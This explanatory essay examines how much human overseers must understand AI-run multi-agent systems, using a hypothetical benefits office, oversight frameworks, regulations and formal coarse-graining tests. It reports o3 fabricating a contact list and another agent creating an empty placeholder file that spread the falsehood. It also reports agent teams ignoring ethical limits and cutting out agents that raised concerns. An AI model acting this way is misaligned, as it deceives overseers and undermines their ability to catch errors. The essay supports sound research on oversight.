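# How deeply people must understand AI-run systems to oversee them

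## What overseeing an AI-run system involves

An AI-run system is an organisation, service or process in which AI makes most of the decisions, often through many AI agents at once. The system also includes the databases the agents read, the limits on what they may do, and the staff who can step in. Oversight means watching such a system and being able to change or stop what it does, in order to limit harm. Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly call for oversight, but they seldom specify how well overseers must understand the system. That is hard to specify, partly because "understanding" can mean several different things.

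### From a single model to a system

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report to the Australian government, uses the term "multi-agent system" when more than one agent is running and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents can do this without exchanging messages, for example by writing to the same folder.

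A system differs from a model mainly because of links like these. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file store. In mid-2025 one of the agents, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, while humans kept telling them there was nothing to find. An inspector who tested each agent separately might have caught o3's habit of making things up. But the shared files spread and reinforced the false belief, and a test of one agent alone would leave those files out.

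Agents that behave well individually do not necessarily behave well as a team either. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents that ran on the same model but had different roles. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the experimenters measured mainly against Anthropic's published rules for the model. Human raters, working blind, gave the single agent's consultancy proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38. The transcripts suggest that the teams did worse because a manager agent divided up the job, and agents with a narrow part of it, such as financial projections, tended to overlook limits that applied to the whole job. When some agents did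 raise concerns, other agents stopped emailing them.

That result depends a good deal on the model. With the later Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of three settings but stayed just as wide in the third. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. So somebody has to examine the system itself to find out whether it behaves worse than the model inside it.

Fully AI-run systems are still uncommon. In mid-2026, the companies Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, and agents that dealt with customers usually had one narrow job. Some governments have larger plans. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that AI agents would deliver half of its government services within two years, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). In late November, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 partners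 had joined the effort. It is unclear how much of this will run without people. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it counts services that AI assists, but that problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

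Welfare benefits are a natural example because the decisions are numerous and matter a great deal to recipients. New Zealand's benefits agency makes millions of decisions a year, and Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* sets out a plan to automate more of the rules-based ones from July 2026. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes*, the plan excludes generative AI and any decision that calls for a staff member's discretion, but it does let the software stop a person's benefit in some circumstances.

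Suppose a benefits office uses AI agents to decide 10,000 claims a day. Some agents read claimants' documents, others check them against the eligibility rules, and others work out the payment and write the letter. The office's 20 human reviewers can each read 25 files a day properly, so together they check 500, or 5%. No human reads the other 9,500 before the decisions go out. Reading everything would take 400 reviewers, which would defeat most of the purpose of using agents. Four hundred people would each have their own blind spots, but Reid and colleagues point out that agents started from one specification share its flaws, so the same mistake can turn up in many files on the same day.

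### When oversight is effective

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to define "effectively". They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person must meet four conditions to serve that purpose.

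Overseers need causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what results from it. A reviewer in a benefits office has this power if they can overturn a refusal, but not if they can only leave comments that nobody reads. Overseers also need self-control, meaning that they can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose mind wanders because so little happens. Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. A reviewer who gets a bonus for closing files quickly may not.

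The remaining condition, epistemic access, is the only one about understanding. The overseer must know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they could do about it, and what would happen if they did. This knowledge cannot replace the other conditions. Reviewers trained to the level of AI engineers still could not provide meaningful oversight if they lacked the authority to hold a payment.

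Sterz and colleagues also allow that overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve their purpose. The definition is deliberately vague about how much is enough, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. That is reasonable for a general definition, but the people who run a particular system must still work out how much its overseers need to know.

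*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, turns the conditions into two activities, monitoring, which relies on the overseer's knowledge, and intervening, which relies on their power to act. The two overlap because intervening sensibly also requires a correct picture of what is going on.

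In a system as large as the benefits office, different people oversee the AI on different timescales. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the office, a reviewer corrects a wrong refusal as it comes up, an analyst notices that refusals have gradually risen over two months and has the agents adjusted, and a compliance officer checks that the whole system is lawful. It would be odd to demand the same understanding of all three. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits built in before anyone switches them on.

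*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly, reserving it for governance and review after the fact, and uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs. The broad sense of "oversight" covers both, and it suits the benefits office, where the same people may hold back a bad decision and also review last month's decisions.

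Manheim and Homewood ask for more understanding from overseers than Sterz and her colleagues do. They say an overseer should generally know the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. But they treat only the ability to detect failures as indispensable. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first missed through inattention, but more review of the same sort will not help if the first missed it because they lacked the understanding to recognise that type of failure. Doubling the staff of the benefits office, for example, would not help with an error that none of them could recognise.

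### Four things "understanding" can mean

An overseer might aim for four kinds of understanding, called targets here.

Prediction means saying correctly, in advance, what the system will do or cause. Suppose the government raises the income limit for a benefit, and a reviewer forecasts that approvals will rise by about 60 a day. If they do, the reviewer has predicted the system in that respect.

Failure detection means noticing in time that the system is doing something dangerous, whether or not anyone knows the cause. For example, if the reviewers see that the office has begun to refuse nearly every claimant with a foreign birth certificate, they have detected a failure even if they have no idea why it is happening.

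Intervention means acting on the system so that its behaviour changes as intended. The reviewers switch off automatic refusals for these claimants and send their files to human staff. The wrongful refusals stop, and payments to everybody else continue as normal.

Mechanistic understanding means knowing which internal parts and steps produce the behaviour, and how. An engineer traces the refusals to two agents. One returns a blank when a date of birth is in an unfamiliar format, and the other treats the blank as a failed identity check.

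The four fit together in this story, but each can occur without the others. A smoke alarm detects a fire that nobody predicted. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. Most drivers can stop their cars with only a vague idea of how brakes work. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere in great detail but still cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next month.

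Of these targets, the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require seems to cover mostly failure detection and intervention. It also includes some prediction, because an overseer has to foresee what an intervention will do. They don't list the system's internal parts by name, although they say that explanations of its outputs can help. An overseer may be able to do without mechanistic understanding, but some failures may be visible only to a person who has it.

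### The case for understanding in layers

Working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for only a few items; psychologists' estimates run from about four to about seven. Nobody can keep hundreds of agents in mind at once, let alone the billions of numbers inside a language model. But nobody can keep a computer chip's billions of transistors in mind either, and engineers still design, test and repair such chips by working in layers. One specialist works on the physics of a single transistor. Another treats transistors as simple switches and joins a handful of them into a logic gate, a small circuit that combines signals. A third uses gates to build a unit that adds numbers, without considering how they work, and several layers further up a programmer writes instructions without thinking about gates at all. Each layer is an abstraction, a simpler description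 that keeps some features and drops the rest.

According to the hierarchical-abstraction argument, people can understand systems of almost any complexity this way, by describing them in layers that are each simple enough to grasp. In the benefits office, the individual agents would be the bottom layer. Above them would come the stages of a claim, then the flow of different types of claim, and at the top a few figures that a director can take in quickly. The chip shows that this approach can succeed on a very large scale. But chip designers work hard to make a gate behave like a gate, whatever happens in the silicon below. Nobody has done the same for a large group of language-model agents, and only tests can show whether their layers are reliable.

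### Why it matters beyond the single office

Some researchers fear a larger loss than a wrongly refused claim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. The researchers think this loss could become effectively irreversible. Much of their argument concerns incentives, but part of it concerns understanding. They expect AI-run bureaucracies to make decisions that are too complex for people to review meaningfully, or whose review depends on more AI. They also argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even when every AI follows its instructions. In the benefits office, that might mean that after ten years of correctly processed claims, no official could explain how the rules had come to affect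 claimants, or knew how to change them.

The thesis is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including Kulveit's, and notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Still, one reason for urgency does not depend on any forecast about civilisation. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it, because they lack practice and feedback. If a benefits office waits ten years to decide what its staff must understand, it may have nobody left who can teach them.

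It therefore has to decide early which of the four targets its overseers need to understand, and for which duties. It also has to find out whether a layered description can give that understanding to 20 people who read one file in twenty.

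## Deciding which kind of understanding a duty calls for

An overseer can work out what they need to understand by asking what they must get right to do a duty well. Without an answer, people may fall back on checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, one of the main things they wanted was a clear account of their role and tasks.

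### Five duties in the benefits office

Before the agents start work, a director has to approve them. The director must predict what will happen to claimants, including how many the agents will wrongly refuse, and can do this without examining how any agent works internally. The office could run the agents on 20,000 old claims whose correct answers it already knows. If they wrongly refuse 400, the director can expect about 200 wrongful refusals among 10,000 new claims a day, provided the new claims resemble the old ones.

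An analyst who watches the running system needs to be able to detect failures, and an accurate forecast is a poor substitute for that. The forecast of 200 wrongful refusals a day could be right every day for a year, including a day in March when all 200 people refused had the same disability. The analyst has to notice that pattern soon enough to help them.

Halting a bad policy requires understanding what an intervention will do. For example, the agents might start treating irregular working hours as a sign of undeclared income and refusing claims from cleaners and taxi drivers. A manager can switch off the agent that checks income, but first needs to know what will happen to the claims. They might pile up, overwhelm the human reviewers, or go straight to payment without an income check.

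Certification can require either a proof or mechanistic understanding. For example, a minister needs one of these to promise parliament that the office will never stop a disabled person's benefit unless a human has agreed, because testing a sample of cases can't guarantee that. Even if 10,000 test cases show no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the office made 10,000 such decisions a day, that rate would mean about three breaches a day.

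The proof may concern something much simpler than the agents. Programmers could make the payments database reject any stop order that lacks a caseworker's signature, and then prove that this small piece of software works. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers already enforce strict limits this way on fuel injectors, which work too fast for a person to supervise. They add that such limits are sufficient on their own only if engineers can formally describe every situation in which the limits must apply. Unfair treatment is much harder to describe formally than a missing signature, so supporting a promise that the agents will never treat anybody unfairly would probably require knowing how they reach their decisions, and might be impossible even then.

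A refused claimant may also want reasons, a demand that doesn't fit neatly under any of the four targets. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to reasons for many high-risk uses, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page describes as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

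An engineer could trace every computation behind a refusal without finding anything the claimant could use in an appeal. A caseworker could write "your savings are €400 over the limit", which the claimant can check against a bank statement, without knowing how the agent read the file. Mechanistic understanding matters here mainly for checking whether the stated reason is the real one. If the agent refused the claim because of the applicant's address, the sentence about savings may be accurate and still hide that. The case for giving reasons is also partly democratic, because citizens can hardly contest rules that nobody will explain.

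### Why the targets are not rungs of a ladder

A person can have a supposedly higher kind of understanding and lack a lower one, so a regulator can't cover every target, from detection up, simply by demanding mechanistic understanding. For example, a cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes according to a simple rule about its neighbours. Somebody who knows every rule may still be unable to predict what the grid will look like after a million steps without running all million.

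People can also detect a problem without understanding the mechanism behind it. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet can tell from the speedometer that the car is going too fast. But a reading that helps people predict an outcome may not give them a way to change it. A barometer can be used to predict a storm, but moving its needle won't stop the storm.

Reaching one target can still help with another. Some of the experts who checked the AI grader could roughly predict where it would go wrong, and they preferred to look for mistakes there rather than read every test. But this help isn't guaranteed, so an office that has reached one target still has to test separately for the others.

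### When a good forecast makes a bad policy

The barometer illustrates a distinction central to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Ordinary statistics can estimate P(storm | low needle), the probability of a storm when somebody sees a low needle. Pearl distinguishes this from P(storm | do(low needle)), the probability of a storm if somebody pushes the needle down, whatever the air pressure. The first probability is high, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the chance of a storm.

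In the benefits office, confusing the two could lead a manager to adopt the opposite of the right policy. Suppose the agents ask some claimants for a bank statement, and the office finds that 7.2% of decisions made with a statement are wrong, against 2.5% of those made without one. A file with a statement is nearly three times as likely to contain an error, so the statement is a sound basis for forecasting errors. A manager might conclude that the statements confuse the agents, and tell them to stop asking.

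However, the agents ask mostly when a claim is complicated. Here are the day's invented figures in full:

| Type of claim | Wrong decisions with a statement | Wrong decisions without a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated (2,000) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Simple (8,000) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 144 of 7,200 (2%) |
| All (10,000) | 188 of 2,600 (7.2%) | 184 of 7,400 (2.5%) |

For both types of claim, a statement halves the error rate. Errors would rise from 372 a day to 560 if the agents stopped asking for statements, and fall to 280 if they always asked.

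To get these last two figures, an analyst takes the error rate for each type of claim and weights it by how common that type is overall. In Pearl's notation:

P(error | do(request)) = Σ P(error | request, type) × P(type)

The sum runs over the two types. The formula gives the right answer only if the analyst has recorded whatever influences both the requests and the errors, which here is the type of claim. If some unrecorded factor influences both, the office can choose at random which claimants get a request and compare the results. An analyst who only wants to know which files to double-check can use the raw percentages.

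Even a correct estimate of what an intervention will do can go out of date. People base their behaviour partly on the policy in force, so a regularity observed under one policy may break under another. This is called the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made the objection in 1976 to the models that governments used to choose economic policy. In older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended partly on what people expected. Once workers and firms came to expect higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment faded.

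A benefits office could run into this quickly. Its analysts might find that claims with the rent in round hundreds are unusually likely to be fraudulent, so the agents start holding these claims back. Within a few weeks, dishonest claimants learn to write €612 instead of €600, and the agents are mostly delaying honest people who round their rent. A one-week trial would probably have looked like a success, because hardly anyone would have had time to learn the rule.

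Some patterns can still be relied on despite the critique. A rule that uses a date of birth from the government's register should last longer than one that uses a number the claimant types in. Before the office acts on a pattern, it has to ask who would gain by breaking it and how easily they could. This applies to detecting failures as well as to policy, because a warning sign may stop working once people know it has consequences.

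### When seeing the workings made people miss mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested directly whether people who can predict a system also notice its mistakes. In the four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $260,000. The other used eight. Some participants saw the numbers their version used, which made the model "clear", while others had a "black box" that gave only a price. This made four groups, plus a fifth that worked with no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two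 versions gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so differences between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were traps. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model did not account for this odd ratio, and it valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million.

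People who saw the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. Judging from the reported statistics, their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups, which is a large effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's results vary.) But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model's answer.

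On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see how the model worked did worse than the black-box group. They stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price, according to the published variance figures. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but most advocates of transparency would expect the opposite. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model.

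The researchers then tried to find out why. They repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, in case New York prices had confused people, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment grew to about a third of a standard deviation. The gap disappeared when another 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model. In the last experiment, half of 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the trap apartments' unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again did worse, by roughly a third of a standard deviation, when they saw no message, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

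Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues suspect that information overload led people who were busy with the model's numbers to overlook the strange apartment. They also suggest that in the first two experiments, people who could predict the model well may have anchored their own estimates on its inflated price, which they had just written down. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would give a lower figure, and this may have brought their own estimates closer to a sensible price. If so, their mistaken idea of how the model worked helped them to correct it. Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the last experiment, which left out the guessing step.

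The experiments are good evidence that people can predict a model's output well and still miss its failures, even when the model is simple enough to state in one sentence. They are weaker evidence against transparency, because the researchers designed the traps by reading the model's numbers and seeing that it put a huge value on bathrooms. Knowing those numbers seems to have distracted people who were estimating prices, but it was very useful to those looking for the model's weak points.

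That is a reason for the benefits office to show the agents' workings to the engineers who test them, and to warn reviewers when a file is unusual. Reviewers might also record their own view of a claim before they see the agents' decision. The experimenters who used the red message already knew which apartments were strange, but the office would need software to pick out strange claims, and that software would miss some.

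It is less clear what the results mean for today's AI. The participants were members of the public, not experienced caseworkers. A language model also has billions of numbers, too many to display next to a claim, so a reviewer is more likely to see a written summary of the agents' reasoning. Prose might overload people less than a column of figures, or it might persuade them more, and an experiment on linear regression can't show which. But the office could copy the method by planting known errors in a few hundred files, showing reviewers different displays, and counting how many errors they catch with each.

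### What current rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on detecting failures and intervening. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt the system "in a safe state", and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

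The article covers prediction only by implication, because nobody can recognise unexpected performance without some idea of what to expect. Its mention of interpretation tools comes closest to mechanistic understanding, but the article does not require overseers to know how a system's parts produce its output. It also does not specify how many failures they must catch, or how fast. Nor does it define a safe state for a benefits office, where stopping the system completely means that new claimants get no money.

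Poursabzi-Sangdeh's results suggest that these requirements could even conflict. An office might install an interpretation tool to help reviewers make sense of the agents' output, and find that they now miss more of the anomalies they are supposed to detect. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias can still overlook bad decisions. The office would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which the article does not explicitly require.

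These duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions about eligibility for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

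American bank regulators put more weight on whether a model's results prove accurate. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The agencies recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. This supports prediction, because a bank that knows how wrong its past estimates were can roughly estimate how wrong the next ones will be. They also recommend continued monitoring, which helps detect failures.

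The agencies are more flexible about mechanistic understanding. They want banks to assess whether a model's design is sound, but accept that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. They are vaguer about intervention. They mention adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs badly, and call for independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes, but their guidance contains nothing as definite as Article 14's stop button. The agencies also concede that substantial risk can remain after rigorous validation. A bank that followed all of this advice would still have no basis for promising that a model will never fail in a particular way.

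The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover language-model agents like those in the benefits office even if a bank ran them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess these systems, but it creates no new requirements for banks.

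The framework calls for stronger controls where a failure would have more serious consequences. A simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), notes that examiners may look at whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. They may also consider whether one round of validation is enough for a system whose behaviour changes with each update. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider how they would suspend a system and reverse its harmful actions.

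Mechanistic understanding matters less. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs as one factor, along with others such as how autonomous the system is and whether anyone can undo its decisions. By that reasoning, an agent that can stop a disabled person's benefit needs closer control than one that drafts letters for staff to check, even if engineers understand both equally well.

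## Building a simplified description and testing it

Once an office decides what its overseers must get right, it has to give them a description of the system that they can hold in mind. According to the hierarchical-abstraction argument, describing a system in layers can achieve this for almost any system. How far this is true depends on how the system's parts affect one another and on which of the four targets the overseers are trying to meet.

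### Why layers often work

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the classic case for layers. It describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though temperatures may still differ greatly between rooms. After several days, the temperature is about the same throughout the building.

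Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Its parts fall into groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Over a short period, each group behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, a group affects the others only through some aggregate, such as its average temperature. So once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the whole building.

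Until the temperature in a room evens out, the average isn't enough to work out how much heat will flow into a cold room next door. Suppose one cubicle is at 10 degrees and another is at 30. The average is 20 whichever cubicle touches the shared wall, but far more heat will leak through if the hot one does.

Simon thought that departments in an organisation work much like rooms, because people mostly deal with a few colleagues nearby. A benefits office could be nearly decomposable too. The agents that read documents might exchange hundreds of messages about a file and then pass on a ten-line record, so a manager could treat document reading as one unit. But Simon noted an exception in the economy, where consumers have strong links to almost every industry. The office's equivalent would be a database that every agent reads and writes. The false contact list in the AI Village spread through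 shared files of this kind, and separating the agents into groups would not have stopped it without also dividing the files.

Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, yet such systems are common in nature. He explains why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to stop to answer the telephone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the small group he is working on when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concludes that complex things evolve much faster when their intermediate stages are stable, so most of the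 complex things that exist have layers.

One objection to the comparison with computer chips is that engineers designed chips in layers, while nobody designed a language model that way. Training adjusts a model's billions of numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and no step requires tidy parts. Simon's story partly answers this objection by showing that layers can appear without a designer. But the story depends on half-built things falling apart, and a half-trained network doesn't. Engineers can pause the training, save the numbers and continue the next day. So the story gives much less reason to expect layers inside a language model than inside a living cell.

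The outlook is better for the upper layers of the benefits office, because people design those. They decide which agents share a folder and what passes from one stage to the next, and they can keep parts of the system separate where they want to.

Simon offered two explanations for why layered descriptions succeed. People may understand the world because it has layers, or they may notice mainly the parts that do, while systems without layers "escape our observation and our understanding". He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

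### Whether people can explain anything explicable

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, and people can invent new concepts when the old ones fail. When people seem unable to understand something, Deutsch thinks they lack speed or memory, and technology can supply more of both. On this view, no AI could have an explanation that people were incapable of understanding.

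The astronomer Martin Rees replies in *On the Future* (2018) that being able to compute something is different from grasping it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that a few lines of code can draw. Anyone can follow the code, but nobody who has only read it can picture the shape as they would picture a circle.

The force of Rees's objection depends on what an overseer is trying to achieve. If the goal is prediction, a reviewer who can press a button and get a correct forecast has met it, even if they understand nothing. The objection has more force if the goal is mechanistic understanding. It also has some force if the goal is detecting failures, because a person who only runs the calculation may not recognise a danger that nobody thought to list.

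Deutsch's argument also leaves out two things an office needs. It needs an explanation by a deadline, since one that takes a team five years to work out will not help with this week's claims. It also needs a description much shorter than the system itself. Simon points out that if no part of a structure can be inferred from any other, the structure is its own simplest description. For example, each digit in a list of a million random digits is easy to understand, but no complete description of the list is shorter than the list itself.

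AI systems are clearly not random in that way. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that things that happen repeatedly usually have a compact explanation. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, and chemists eventually learned why, even though nobody can predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember. Intelligence also recurs, and the human brain that evolved to chip stone axes can design nuclear reactors. But the supplement concedes that a particular language model might have no short, complete description, because the machinery behind one habit could be spread over a thousand places in the network.

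A mechanic's model of a car's differential, the gears that let the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds, predicts precisely how the gears will turn. It does not cover what happens when the teeth wear down, and the mechanic knows that. An overseer needs a simplified description whose limits are equally clear.

### The formal test

We can check mathematically whether a simplified description works. Let x be the complete state of the benefits office at one moment, including every open claim, every agent's instructions and everything in the database. Let F be one step of the real system, so F(x) is the state a week later. Let t turn a complete state into a summary, such as the percentage of claims refused that week. Physicists call this coarse-graining. Let f be a rule for predicting next week's summary from this week's.

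There are now two ways to get next week's summary. The slow way is to let the real office run for a week and then summarise it, which gives t(F(x)). The quick way is to summarise the office today and apply the simple rule, which gives f(t(x)). If both give the same answer from every starting state, the description is closed: people can work out its next state from its present one, without the detail they dropped. (Where chance plays a part, the two ways must give the same probabilities.)

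Each target puts its own condition on the summary:

| Target | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prediction | t(F(x)) = f(t(x)) for every state x |
| Intervention | t(Fₐ(x)) = fₐ(t(x)) for every state x and every lever a |
| Failure detection | If t(x) = t(y), then x and y are both dangerous or both safe |
| Mechanistic understanding | A chain of summaries leads from the parts to the top, and each link meets the conditions for prediction and intervention |

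A lever is anything the overseers can do to the system, such as switching off an agent. Fₐ is what happens in the real office in the week after they pull lever a, and fₐ is the simple rule for the same week. In the condition for detection, "dangerous" must include any state that will lead to harm before anyone can prevent it, because an alarm that sounds afterwards is too late.

A useless summary can easily meet the first condition. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that even a summary that merges every state into one passes tests of consistency. If a director records only that the benefits office exists, the forecast that it will exist next week will be correct. So an overseer has to say what they want to know before testing a summary.

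The two answers will rarely agree exactly, and *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) calls the gap between them "closure error". If the forecast refusal rate drifts from the true one by 0.1 percentage points a week, always in the same direction, an uncorrected forecast will be about five points out after a year. An analyst who corrects it against the true figure every Monday will never be more than 0.1 points out. A slightly inaccurate summary can therefore be good enough for prediction. Small inaccuracies are a bigger problem for detection, because the summary may merge the two states that the analyst needs to tell apart.

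### One refusal rate, two offices

Suppose the office decides 50,000 claims in a five-day week, 10,000 of them from disabled people, and refuses 20% of all claims. In one version, the agents refuse disabled claimants and others at the same rate, 2,000 and 8,000 people respectively, and every refusal follows the rules. In the other, the agents refuse all 10,000 disabled claimants and nobody else.

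The refusal rate is 20% in both the safe state and the dangerous one. If the agents go on as they are, the rate will still be 20% next week, so the rule "same as last week" always predicts it correctly. This summary passes the test for prediction but fails the test for detection, because it is the same in both states.

The refusal rate alone also can't predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose all the refusals in the fair office come from the agent that checks income, and all those in the unfair office come from the agent that checks medical evidence. If the manager switches off the medical agent, the rate stays at 20% in the fair office but falls to zero in the unfair one. Both offices started at 20%, so no rule based only on that rate and the agent switched off can predict both results.

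The obvious fix is to report one rate for disabled claimants and another for everybody else. The fair office then shows 20% and 20%, and the unfair one shows 100% and 0%. This exposes that kind of unfairness, but the agents might instead refuse people with foreign birth certificates, or only disabled people with foreign birth certificates who rent from a relative. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each claimant, there are more than a million possible combinations, and the office has only 50,000 claims a week, so most combinations would have no claims. The office can't watch for every kind of unfairness by adding columns to the summary, so somebody has to choose which dangers to look for.

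### Systems without a shortcut

Some systems seem impossible to summarize. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its later states much faster than by running every step. He suspected that many cellular automata are irreducible and that such processes are common in nature.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducible systems might still have predictable summaries. They used the 256 simplest automata, each a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, tried different ways of giving each block a single colour, and checked by computer whether the blocks followed a simple rule of their own. They accepted only exact matches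 and found at least one valid summary for 240 of the 256.

Rule 146 is an example of this. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The result looks random. If we divide the row into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black, the blocks follow a much simpler automaton, rule 128, in which a block stays black only if both neighbouring blocks are also black.

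The reason is that under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, whatever surrounds it. We can predict without running the automaton that a stretch of 101 cells will be down to three after 49 steps.

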